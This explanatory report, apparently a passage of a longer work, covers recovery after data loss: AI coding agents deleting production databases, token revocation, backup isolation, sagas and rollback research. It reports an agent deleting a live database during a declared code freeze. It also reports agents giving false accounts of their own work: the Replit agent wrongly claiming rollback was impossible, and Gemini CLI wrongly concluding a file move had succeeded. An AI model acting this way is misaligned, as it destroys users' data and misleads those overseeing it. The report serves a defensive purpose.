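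He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the resources it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list. The list changed while the agent was cleaning up:

1. Grigorev wanted to add a second website. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put it in the same Terraform project as the courses, although Claude Code advised him to keep them separate.
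2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began to build everything again. He stopped it partway and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer, so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it, and the list of production resources replaced the list of duplicates. Grigorev didn't notice.
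4. The agent had been removing duplicates individually. It now proposed `terraform destroy` as cleaner and simpler, which sounded sensible to Grigorev, and he let it run.

At about 11 p.m. the course site went down. The database was gone, along with the network and load balancers around it. Grigorev wasn't alarmed at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. But the control panel showed no snapshots. The event log recorded that night's backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on the entry.

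The cause was the cascading deletion described above. In the forum post *AWS RDS aurora cluster / instance*, about a related AWS database product, Hannes had asked Terraform's makers for a way to keep automated backups, because the default was to delete them with the database. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, later told the incident-software company Rootly in *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that this was "completely new information to me".

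Around midnight he contacted AWS. He wrote in his post that he first opened a support ticket, but said in the interview that his plan allowed only questions about products, not technical requests. He paid for Business Support, which added about 10% to his bill and promised a reply within an hour when a live system was down. Support staff answered in about 40 minutes. They confirmed that his request had deleted the database and every snapshot, but then found a snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. After a 40- to 60-minute call, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team.

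AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion, and it appeared in Grigorev's control panel. He rebuilt the database from it and checked the contents. One table, which held students' answers, had 1,943,200 rows. The site was back by about 10 p.m. on Friday.

In this case D was a matter of minutes and E was about three hours. Most of the outage came after AWS had found the copy, and Grigorev doesn't know what the internal team was doing during that time. The recovery point is less clear because he doesn't give the snapshot's time. A snapshot from 2 a.m. would have been 21 hours old when the agent ran the command, so a day's homework could have been missing, but he writes that AWS restored everything.

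According to AWS's documentation, customers can't recover automated backups they didn't choose to retain. On the same page, AWS advises anyone who deleted a database by accident to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. AWS may therefore be able to restore a backup that the customer can't. Six days is much longer than 48 hours, and in the Friday-evening example, 81 hours would remain on Monday morning. But the customer has to know to ask, and AWS doesn't promise that recovery will be possible.

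Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that AWS support helped Grigorev restore the data. Anthropic had no part in the recovery and, Nolan adds, hadn't answered a request for comment.

Grigorev now exports backups to AWS's file storage, S3, outside Terraform's control and with versioning on. He has also enabled deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Every night an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a simple query on it and leaves it stopped but ready. The job takes 20 to 30 minutes. It tests the backup and cuts the likely recovery time from a day to less than an hour.

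These measures would protect against another `terraform destroy`. They are weaker against an agent with broad AWS credentials, because the copies are in the same AWS account as the database and, as Grigorev acknowledges, a command can turn off deletion protection. He told Rootly that separate accounts would be right for a team but too much overhead for one person. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, so he relies on limited access as well as copies.

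### Wrong answers about whether a copy exists

What an agent tells its user about the damage can keep the user from looking for a copy of the lost data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, which supplied both the agent and the platform. Although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

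The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to his posts, quoted in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of The Register's report. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, which probably means Lemkin triggered it himself.

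The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin had the copy and the authority to restore it the whole time. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement. If he had believed it for longer, E would have grown until the saved versions expired or he gave up. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

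Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, made the opposite mistake. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how it destroyed a user's files by moving them, one at a time, to a folder that didn't exist. It found the original folder empty and concluded that the move had worked. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for the files in the missing folder. Checking the list of versions or asking the provider is more reliable than asking the agent.

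Provider staff can also give discouraging answers. In *Postgres volume lost*, posted on 13 April 2026, a Railway user who had deleted the wrong volume through the API asked whether any of Railway's infrastructure backups could help (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, without mentioning the company's disaster backups. Eleven days later, an agent made the same API call against PocketOS. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway first indicated it couldn't recover the data, but later did.

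It isn't clear whether Railway could have helped antjanlaban. The disaster copy may have been too old or damaged, or staff may have continued the conversation in a duplicate thread the employee mentioned. But when a provider tells a customer that a deletion is permanent, the customer has little reason to keep asking, and only the provider can check whether a usable copy exists.

### A television season without a working backup

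In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, because the finished edit had been lost. The cause is disputed. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the whole project. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarized that report and noted that TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about AI involvement.

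TV4 then investigated and blamed human error. Its program director said that a backup had failed and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treats the AI claim as disputed, while *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) repeats it as fact in its main text. TV4's finding is stronger evidence than the anonymous account because it comes from a named official after an inquiry. But TV4 ran the inquiry itself and hasn't published its evidence.

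The cause makes little difference to the recovery. The original footage survived, so the editors could edit the season again but could not restore the lost edit. Örn estimates the lost work at many hundreds of days. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

According to both accounts, there was no usable backup. TV4 hasn't explained whether the system never made a copy, made a damaged one or lost a good one with the original. A test restoration like Grigorev's nightly one could have revealed a missing or damaged copy beforehand, but it wouldn't have prevented a good copy from being deleted with the original.

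### Why restoring only some customers is slow

A provider can have a recent, protected copy and still need two weeks to restore it, as Atlassian did in April 2022 after an accident that involved no AI. One team asked another to delete an old app from customers' sites but gave it the IDs of the sites themselves. The deletion API accepted either kind of ID without a warning. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April, a script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

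The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started, and Atlassian traced the problem to the script by 08:53. Its backups went back 30 days. For most customers, it could restore data to its state five minutes before the deletion, which met its target of losing no more than one hour of data. But it missed its target for recovery time. The first customers regained access on 8 April and the last on 18 April.

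The delay came from how Atlassian stored the data. Each of its databases held records from many customers, and more than 99.6% of customers were still working normally. Restoring a whole database to an earlier state would have erased their new work. Engineers instead had to extract each affected customer's records from the backup and insert them into systems in constant use. They had practiced this for single sites but not for hundreds.

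The engineers' first method created a new site for each deleted one. It took around 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. This was partly because the new sites had new identification numbers, while other records and outside companies' apps still pointed to the old ones. At that pace the work would have taken three weeks. On 9 April the engineers proposed a second method, which reused the old numbers, cut the process to just over 30 steps and restored a site in about 12 hours. They recovered 112 sites with the first method and 771 with the second.

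The script also deleted the contact details of site administrators, so Atlassian couldn't easily reach the affected customers. Many of those customers couldn't report the problem in the normal way either, because the support form required a valid site address, which they no longer had. Like backups, contact details and a way to request help need to be kept where the same error can't affect them.

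Atlassian promised afterwards to make every deletion a soft delete and to practice restoring many sites at once. In a November update, it reported that it had reduced the number of services that can carry out deletions and was preparing to add a delay before whole sites are deleted.

An agent's deployer should expect the same difficulty on any platform that stores customers' data together. A provider that says it has a backup may mean that it can restore every customer's data after a disaster, which is different from, and sometimes easier than, restoring one customer's data while the platform is running normally.

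### Copies with another service or another provider

UniSuper, an Australian retirement fund with more than 600,000 members, lost part of its computing infrastructure in May 2024 because its provider, Google Cloud, made a mistake. Again, no AI was involved. Google staff had left one field blank when they set up a private cloud for the fund in early 2023. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the system defaulted to a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. Google sent no warning because its system warned customers only about deletions they had requested.

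UniSuper had duplicate infrastructure, but the deletion removed both the primary and secondary systems, and the outage lasted at least a week, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted*. Replication keeps a second system up to date in case the first one fails, but it isn't a backup because a deletion can reach both copies.

The usual lesson from the case is to keep a copy with a different company. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) argues that the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google without a third-party backup. Google credits the recovery to both third-party backup software and backups in its own storage service in the same region. It also told reporters that further backups it had made for UniSuper were accessible, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter"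 in setup*. Google has an interest in emphasizing its own copies, but the two accounts are compatible, because the deletion affected one service and did not reach copies in another service at the same company.

A copy held by another company also protects against the loss of the whole account. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, after which The Pragmatic Engineer republished the article. A backup in a second Google service under the same account would probably have been little use to Railway that day. An external copy also lets a deployer restore its data without waiting for the platform's staff, but only if the deployer's agent doesn't also hold the credentials for that copy.

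### The cost of keeping copies longer

The cost of storage limits how long businesses can keep backups. Storage for a small database is cheap. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for bucket storage, so a week of daily 100-gigabyte dumps costs about $10.50 a month, and 90 days of them cost $135. If each dump is 10 terabytes, the 90-day archive costs $13,500 a month. Compression and incremental backups, which store only what has changed, lower these figures. According to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*, AWS keeps an Aurora database cluster's automated backups free for one day after a customer deletes the cluster, which would not cover a weekend, and charges for longer retention.

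Privacy law, like cost, is a reason to keep backups for less time. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many circumstances require an organization to erase their personal data without undue delay. If a driver makes such a request to a car rental firm, the firm can remove her record from the live database that afternoon, but a monthly snapshot may contain it for another 89 days. If the snapshot is immutable, the firm can't remove the record sooner. The regulation sets no separate period for backups, so how long is acceptable depends on the circumstances and the regulator.

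Restoring an older copy also brings back the driver's erased record. The firm can keep a minimal list of erasure requests apart from the database and repeat the erasures after every restoration. When the platform restores the data, it won't have this list unless the firm provides it. Copies that only the provider can see are harder to deal with, because the firm can't check whether they contain the record or tell the driver when it will be deleted.

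## Credentials for stopping an agent and for restoring data

Restoring lost data from a copy requires credentials, which are often different from those needed to stop an agent or cut off its access. Each of these three sets of credentials may be held by a different organization.

Whoever controls the computer on which an agent runs can stop it. That is the deployer for a coding agent on an employee's laptop, and the vendor for an agent on the vendor's servers, though the deployer may also have a stop button there. The platform that issued the agent's token can normally revoke the agent's access by invalidating the token. Restoring data requires access to a copy and permission to write it back.

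Stopping an agent, revoking its token and restoring data can't substitute for one another. If a deployer stops the agent, anyone else who has the token can still use it. If the platform revokes the token, the agent keeps running and can use any other credentials it can reach. Both steps can limit further damage, but neither restores data.

### The life of a token

Many online services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without handing over a password. Suppose a car rental firm connects a vendor's scheduling agent to its online calendar. The calendar provider shows a manager the permissions the agent requests, called the token's scope. If the manager agrees, the provider issues the vendor an access token and a longer-lasting refresh token. The agent sends the access token with every request, and when that token expires, it uses the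 refresh token to get a new one. The vendor stores both tokens, and the rental firm may never see either.

Some agents use a person's own login instead. The service then can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's, as Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) explains in summarizing a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. The white paper proposes giving the agent a separate credential that shows whom it is acting for. The deployer could then also revoke the agent's access without locking the person out.

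*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard procedure for revoking a token. The program that holds the token asks the issuing server to invalidate it, and the server checks that the token belongs to that program. So in the calendar example, the vendor can use this procedure but the rental firm can't. The firm can still withdraw its permission in other ways, such as through the calendar's settings page, and the calendar provider can invalidate the token without a request if it suspects a threat.

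Revocation doesn't always take effect at once. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Some access tokens are self-contained, meaning the service can check them without contacting the server that issued them. Unless the service adds another check, it will accept a revoked token of this kind until the token expires.

Suppose an agent receives a self-contained access token at 14:00, valid for one hour, and begins deleting one record per second. At 14:10 the deployer revokes the refresh token. The agent can't get another access token, but the current one works until 15:00, long enough for 3,000 more deletions. If access tokens lasted five minutes, the agent could delete at most 300 more records. Stopping the agent itself at 14:10 would prevent nearly all further deletions, if the deployer can stop it. Even then, a platform may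 finish a large job that it accepted before the agent stopped.

Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes a way for an outside party, such as a company's login provider or security software, to have a service revoke all of one user's tokens. A success reply would mean only that revocation has begun. The draft makes confirmation that it has finished optional, so a security team might not know when it is safe to start restoring data. If an agent shares an employee's identity, revoking its tokens this way also logs the employee out.

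### Scope on Railway

The token that PocketOS's agent found had the widest of the four levels of access that Abdelwahab lists for Railway:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, in every workspace the user belongs to |
| Workspace token | One workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth | The permissions that a user explicitly grants to an outside application |

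The first three levels limit where a token works, and only OAuth is described as limiting what a token can do. A project token for staging would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but The Daily WTF's test showed that a project token for managing web addresses in production would not have.

Railway also offers agents a hosted MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. The user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, and the agent can use only a fixed set of tools. This arrangement removes the immediate problem at PocketOS, which was a long-lived token in a forgotten file. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool in a permitted project, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that these limits keep an agent from being able to "go rogue" is too strong.

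Workspace administrators can separately turn off certain actions for other members. When Abdelwahab wrote, they could block two ways of exposing a service to the public internet, but not deletion.

### Keeping the restoring credential out of the agent's reach

Backups are safer if the agent's credentials don't give access to them. AWS warns of a similar danger from intruders, who can use one stolen credential to affect both backups and live systems when the two share logins.

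Deletion protection stops the platform from deleting a resource, but a command can turn it off, as Grigorev acknowledged after losing his course database. Keeping backups in a separate account is stronger protection because the agent has no login there.

AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes a more elaborate version. The customer keeps backups in an isolated vault and sets up a second AWS organization for recovery, with its own logins and a team of approvers. If the customer loses control of its main account, someone in a recovery account requests access to the vault. Once enough approvers agree, AWS creates an access point that lets the recovery account restore the backups but not change or delete them. Without this route, the customer would need AWS's support staff to regain access to its account.

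The approvers can also delay recovery. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a request expires after 24 hours and a missing reply counts as a rejection, so one failed request can add a day. In March 2026 AWS added test requests, which show whether approvers have left or stopped responding (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). After an ordinary agent mistake, though, the deployer can usually still log in to its own account and restore from the vault without the approvers, so the isolation of the backups matters more than the approval process.

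In Microsoft's Azure cloud, a customer can attach a Resource Guard to its backups. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes this as a second layer of permission owned by a different administrator. That administrator must approve any attempt to turn off soft delete. The customer can also require approval for deleting backups or shortening how long they are kept.

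Neither system requires approval for deleting a live database. Microsoft states that the guard does not cover actions taken directly on the live data. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026) lists four operations, all of which concern backup vaults. The agent can still cause an outage, but it is less likely to destroy the backup needed to recover from it.

### When the approvers work for different companies

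AWS customers can share an approval team across accounts, including accounts outside their organization. On Azure, the guard can belong to a different tenant (another organization's separate area of the cloud), and Microsoft says the backup administrator then joins that tenant as a guest. In AWS's examples, the approvers are the customer's staff, but a deployer could also appoint people from an IT contractor or its agent vendor.

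The threshold determines which company has a veto. Suppose a team has three approvers from the deployer and two from the vendor. If three approvals are enough, the deployer can authorize access alone. If four are required, at least one must come from the vendor, which can block access by not replying. The deployer would also need a vendor vote to remove the vendor's approvers, because changes to an active team require the team's approval.

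The security of shared approval also depends on who manages the approvers' logins. Since February 2026, AWS has required each approver to enter a code sent by email before voting. The codes are meant to stop administrators of the login system from resetting an approver's credentials and voting as that person (AWS, 2026). This protection matters more when one company manages the logins of another company's approvers.

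Splitting control between companies protects backups well. On Azure, an intruder with one company's credentials can't carry out a guarded operation unless an administrator at the other company approves it. Microsoft rates this arrangement as the most secure but relatively difficult to test. The same split can make restoring data harder, because the approver may have no duty to agree, and two companies arguing over who caused the damage may be slow to cooperate.

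### The Salesloft Drift compromise

In August 2025, an intruder copied data from many companies using tokens that belonged to Drift, a chat agent that answers visitors on companies' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support tickets, so Drift's owner, the sales software company Salesloft, held tokens for their Salesforce accounts. The agent itself made no mistake, but the case shows who can revoke an agent's tokens when hundreds of organizations depend on them.

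According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page of security notices, the intruder had access to Salesloft's code repositories between March and June. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the intruder used the tokens to export data from Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

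The table shows who cut off access and what enabled them to do so. It combines dates from Salesloft and Google with dates from two customers, Cloudflare (2025) and Workday.

| Date | Party | Step | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft, with Salesforce | Revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens | Token holder and platform |
| 23 August | Workday | Disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens | Account owner |
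| 25 August | Cloudflare | Disabled Drift's user account and revoked its credentials | Account owner |
| 28 August | Google | Revoked Drift's email tokens and blocked its link to Google Workspace | Platform |
| 28 August | Salesforce | Disabled all Salesloft products' connections | Platform |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Took Drift offline | Operator of the agent |

The token revocation on 20 August covered every customer's Salesforce connection, so no customer had to act first. But it came two days after the last theft, according to Google's dates, and three days after the intruder copied Cloudflare's support tickets in just over three minutes. It prevented further use of the tokens but did not recover the data already taken.

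It also covered only Salesforce. On 9 August the intruder had used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and Google revoked those tokens on 28 August. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which work like long-lived passwords for software. Salesloft couldn't revoke these keys, so each customer had to do it inside the other service. On 27 August Salesloft advised customers about this, according to PagerDuty's *Salesloft Drift Data Breach* (2025).

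In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Customers that did so gave Drift new tokens before investigators had established how the intruder obtained the old ones. Salesloft didn't shut down Drift until 16 days after the notice.

Customers could also have revoked Drift's access themselves, but they needed to know there was a reason to. PagerDuty learned of a security issue on 20 August and of the attack on 23 August. Cloudflare received its first notification on 23 August, three days after Salesloft posted a notice on its website. Elastic received no notification that it was affected. It started its own investigation after the public disclosure on 26 August and found that one email account had been exposed through Drift.

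Salesforce's broader cutoff on 28 August disconnected Salesloft's main sales product as well as Drift, although Salesloft had found no sign of malicious activity in that product's connections. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), a log of the outage, records that the company was investigating unexplained disconnections at 3:59 p.m. and at 6:42 p.m. attributed them to Salesforce's decision. The connection returned on 7 September. By then, each system had recorded work that the other lacked, so Salesloft's staff had to help each customer reconcile its records before turning synchronization back on.

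Backups couldn't reverse the main harm, because the intruder had copied the customers' data rather than deleting it. The intruder was also searching that data for passwords and keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in its stolen tickets and replaced them. It saw no suspicious use of them. Its customers had also pasted passwords for other companies' services into tickets. Cloudflare couldn't replace those, so it warned the customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft. Most affected companies ran similar searches, but Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* noted that it was not yet clear whether they had acted quickly enough to prevent misuse.

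### The cost of narrow access

Narrow scopes and approvals can make agents less useful. An agent that lacks a permission halfway through a task has to stop and ask, and a person may take hours to reply. AWS itself advises against multi-party approval for operations that can't wait or whose risk doesn't justify the work of running an approval team.

This objection is strongest against requiring approval for routine actions. It is much weaker against the safeguards for backups, because an agent fixing code or answering customers seldom needs to shorten a retention window or open a recovery vault. Neither a separate backup account nor soft delete slows the agent down, though the deployer has to set up the account and maintain a second set of logins.

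Narrow scope is harder to judge because somebody has to predict what the agent will need. DataRobot's *Identity as a lifecycle, not a setting* argues that temporary permissions suit agents better than people, because software can request a credential for one step and give it up afterwards with little delay. That is plausible when a system can grant permissions automatically, but somebody still has to decide which requests it should refuse. DataRobot also sells software for running agents and offers no measurements to support its argument.

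How much access deployers usually grant is also uncertain. Abdelwahab acknowledges that on Railway "the path of least resistance" gave PocketOS's token more access than its work required. At Cloudflare, the credential for a website chat tool was enough to list every type of record in Salesforce and export the text of support tickets. That looks broader than a chat tool needs, though Cloudflare doesn't say what permissions it granted or why. Both cases became public because something went wrong, so they don't show how common such grants are. But they suggest that deployers may accept broad access without deciding that the agent needs it, in which case they would lose little by narrowing it.

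## Reversing a task that ran across several organizations' systems

The recoveries described so far restored data in one place, such as a database on one company's servers. An agent can also change records at several companies in a single task, for example by buying goods from one and booking their delivery with another. No company can then reverse the whole task. The seller can cancel the order but not the delivery. It also won't restore an old backup to remove one mistaken order, because that would erase every order placed since the backup was made.

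### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit, a standard method in databases, makes a change in several systems or in none of them. One program acts as the coordinator:

1. The coordinator asks each system to prepare. Each system checks that it can make the change, locks the records involved so that nobody else can alter them, and votes yes or no.
2. If every vote is yes, the coordinator tells the systems to commit, which makes the change final. If any vote is no, they all drop it.

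In two-phase commit, if one system votes no, nothing takes effect, so there is nothing to reverse. But a system that has voted yes can't withdraw that vote. If the coordinator crashes before announcing the result, that system has to keep its records locked until it receives the outcome. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a design for several agents working on one task, avoids two-phase commit because of this risk and the extra coordination.

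The method suits databases that belong to one company, where an engineer can release a stuck lock. A courier has little reason to let a stranger's software lock a delivery slot indefinitely. Companies do offer temporary holds, and the company that grants a hold decides when it expires. A hotel may hold a room until six o'clock, and a card payment often starts with an authorization, which reserves money for the seller to collect later. An agent that gets every hold before confirming anything will have fewer steps to reverse, though one hold can still expire while the agent is confirming the others.

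### Sagas

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, in which each step takes effect immediately. A saga divides a long task into steps T1, T2, …, Tn and pairs each step with a compensation, C1, C2, …, Cn. If a step fails, the compensations for the completed steps run in reverse order. If T4 fails, for instance, the full sequence is:

T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

T4 needs no compensation as long as it really had no effect.

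Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, gave sagas a formal definition that shows why they are harder to run between companies. Steps from different sagas can be interleaved in any way, so other people may act on the result of a step before its compensation runs. The paper describes compensations partly through a relation called "force-commit-on-abort", in which one transaction must commit if another aborts. In a saga, this means that a compensation has to succeed whenever the saga as a whole fails. A company can arrange this in its own database by retrying until the compensation works, but another company can refuse to run it.

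Some steps have no useful compensation, so designers also mark a point of no return, called the pivot. According to Microsoft, once the pivot succeeds, compensations no longer matter and every later step must be completed. Those steps should be safe to repeat so that the software can keep retrying them. Microsoft's design guidance page *compensating transaction* advises putting irreversible steps after all the critical checks. arc42's software design reference page *saga pattern* lists sending an email or a payout before the pivot as a typical mistake.

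A failed step doesn't always require compensation. AWS's *saga patterns* guide distinguishes backward recovery, which reverses the earlier steps, from forward recovery, which retries the failed step and continues. Forward recovery suits temporary infrastructure faults.

### Reversing a $2,150 order

Suppose that on Tuesday morning a furniture shop's agent arranges an order for a café. It orders 40 chairs from a manufacturer at $50 each, pays the $2,000 by card, books a courier for $150 and emails the café a delivery date. The prices and deadlines in this example are invented, but terms like these are common.

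| Step | Compensation | Cost | Deadline | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: order the chairs | C1: cancel the order | $100 | Tuesday 17:00 | Manufacturer |
| T2: pay $2,000 | C2: refund the payment | None, but takes several days | Follows C1 | Manufacturer |
| T3: book the courier | C3: cancel the booking | $40 | Wednesday 12:00 | Courier |
| T4: email the café | C4: send a correction | Staff time | Before the café acts on the email | Nobody, but the café has to read it |

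The fourth step fails because the café's mail server rejects the message. The sensible response is to resend it or have someone call (forward recovery) rather than cancel $2,150 of purchases.

At 15:00 an employee calls the café's owner, who says the café is closing and no longer needs the chairs. The shop agrees to release the owner from the order and now wants to reverse the first three steps. If the manufacturer and the courier both accept, the reversal costs $140 and the shop gets $2,010 back.

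The standard order, C3, C2, C1, is wrong here. C1 has to come before C2 because the manufacturer won't refund the payment until it has accepted the cancellation. C1 also has the earliest deadline. It should come before C3 too, because if the shop canceled the courier and the manufacturer then refused to cancel the order, the shop would own 40 chairs and have no way to collect them. Chang and Geng's design records which steps depend on which and uses that record to work out the order of compensations. To work between companies, the record also has to include the other companies' terms.

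Delay raises the cost. If the manufacturer packs the chairs at 17:00 and then charges $400 to take them back, reversing the task costs $440. After noon on Wednesday the courier keeps its whole fee, which raises the cost to $550. A return would then recover only $1,600, so the shop would do better to keep the chairs if it could sell them for more than that.

If the email had gone through, the shop would also have had to send a correction. A fault can leave the agent unsure whether a step succeeded. For example, if the connection drops after the courier's system accepts a booking but before it replies, the agent thinks the booking (T3) failed and skips the cancellation (C3), so a van still arrives on Thursday. arc42 describes a similar case in which a delayed charge arrives after its refund. The agent, or whoever takes over from it, should check the status of any uncertain step with the company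 responsible for it before deciding what to reverse.

Somebody also has to keep the list of completed steps, with the booking numbers and cancellation terms. If the list exists only in the agent's working memory, containment can make compensation harder, because stopping the agent halfway through the order leaves the shop with some steps done and no record of how to reverse them. Chang and Geng store this information outside the model, and arc42 recommends an alert for the oldest unfinished saga.

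### Refunds and chargebacks

The shop needs the manufacturer's consent for a refund, but card payments also have a procedure for reversing a charge when the seller refuses. It is called a chargeback, and it gives each party a role:

1. The cardholder disputes the charge with the bank that issued the card.
2. If the dispute fits one of the card network's categories, the issuing bank sends it to the seller's bank, which normally takes the money back from the seller.
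3. The seller accepts the loss or contests it with evidence, such as proof of delivery.
4. If the banks still disagree, the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, can decide.

This is unusual among the compensations discussed here because the rules settle in advance who must act, by when and on what grounds. The network can enforce them because both banks have contracts with it. No comparable body can enforce rules on the courier and the manufacturer.

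Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit, also sets deadlines. A cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing a billing error to report it in writing. The card issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve it. The furniture shop is a business, so it would mostly depend on the card network's rules and its contract with its bank.

The grounds for a chargeback fit sellers' mistakes and fraud better than agents' mistakes. The shop has a good case if the manufacturer takes the money and never sends the chairs. But if the agent orders 400 chairs instead of 40 and the manufacturer delivers 400, the manufacturer has filled the order as placed. The shop could argue that the payment was unauthorized, but Regulation Z defines unauthorized use as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, from which the cardholder gets no benefit. A business that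 gives an agent its card details has probably given it at least apparent authority. This is an inference from a rule written about people, and a court could decide otherwise.

Newer rules for agent payments deal mainly with proof. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. It uses signed records called mandates. One kind shows the exact items and price a person approved, and another shows the instructions the person left for an agent shopping alone. In a dispute, a bank can compare these with the purchase, which helps the buyer if the agent exceeded its instructions and the seller if the instructions were vague. For example, a signed request for "chairs for a café, up to $25,000" would cover 400 chairs. The mandates make it easier to decide who is right, but the existing card rules still determine who must return the money.

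### What agent software can roll back

Researchers have built several systems that let agents reverse their own work, but these systems seldom reach beyond one computer or one company. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) covers 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 included any kind of rollback, the fewest for any of the ten capabilities counted, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information.

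The 27 also combine three different things: correcting an agent's stored information, compensating for a partly finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues found the last rarer still, but they give no separate count. They trace the gap partly to agents seldom recording, when they act, what a later reversal would need, and to the usual tests counting a payment as correct if it completes the task. The survey covers research, so it may miss rollback tools that companies have built but not described in papers. Evidence from real use is thin, though. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a review from November 2026, found that support for reliability practices, including rollback, comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, and it counts one production study of agent applications.

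The most complete rollback is in *STRATUS*, where Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Before making changes, STRATUS records the current state. One agent then carries out up to 20 commands, and the software calculates a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts toward the score. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent reverses the listed changes, starting with the latest. In one example, a faulty software version doubles the score from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents.

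Chen and colleagues prove that a repair attempt can't leave the score higher than it was at the start. The proof assumes that every undo works perfectly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. To support the first assumption, STRATUS refuses any action that has no undo or replaces it with a safer one, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Both assumptions are reasonable when one operator controls the whole system. They fail for the furniture shop because the manufacturer keeps processing other orders, and the shop's software can't reverse the manufacturer's charge for a late return. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interactions with outside systems may need compensation that STRATUS doesn't provide.

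Other systems restore less. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's conversation and working folder at each decision, so that a stuck agent can return to an earlier point with notes on what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% without rewinding, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7%. Rewinding gave both models a higher success rate than carrying on, starting again or having another program check each action for safety. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate reviewer to decide when to go back and how far, and reports gains of up to 6.57 percentage points in average success. The "world" it rolls back is a test environment that the researchers can reset.

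These results show that returning to an earlier state helps an agent finish its work, but not that it can repair harm to anyone else. AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder, and Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) returns an agent's entire long-term memory to an earlier version when a user asks in ordinary language, but it doesn't undo changes in outside services either. After this rollback, the agent behaves as if the later events had never happened. That is useful if someone has fed it false information, but risky if the later events include a payment, because the agent may no longer know that it has one to reverse.

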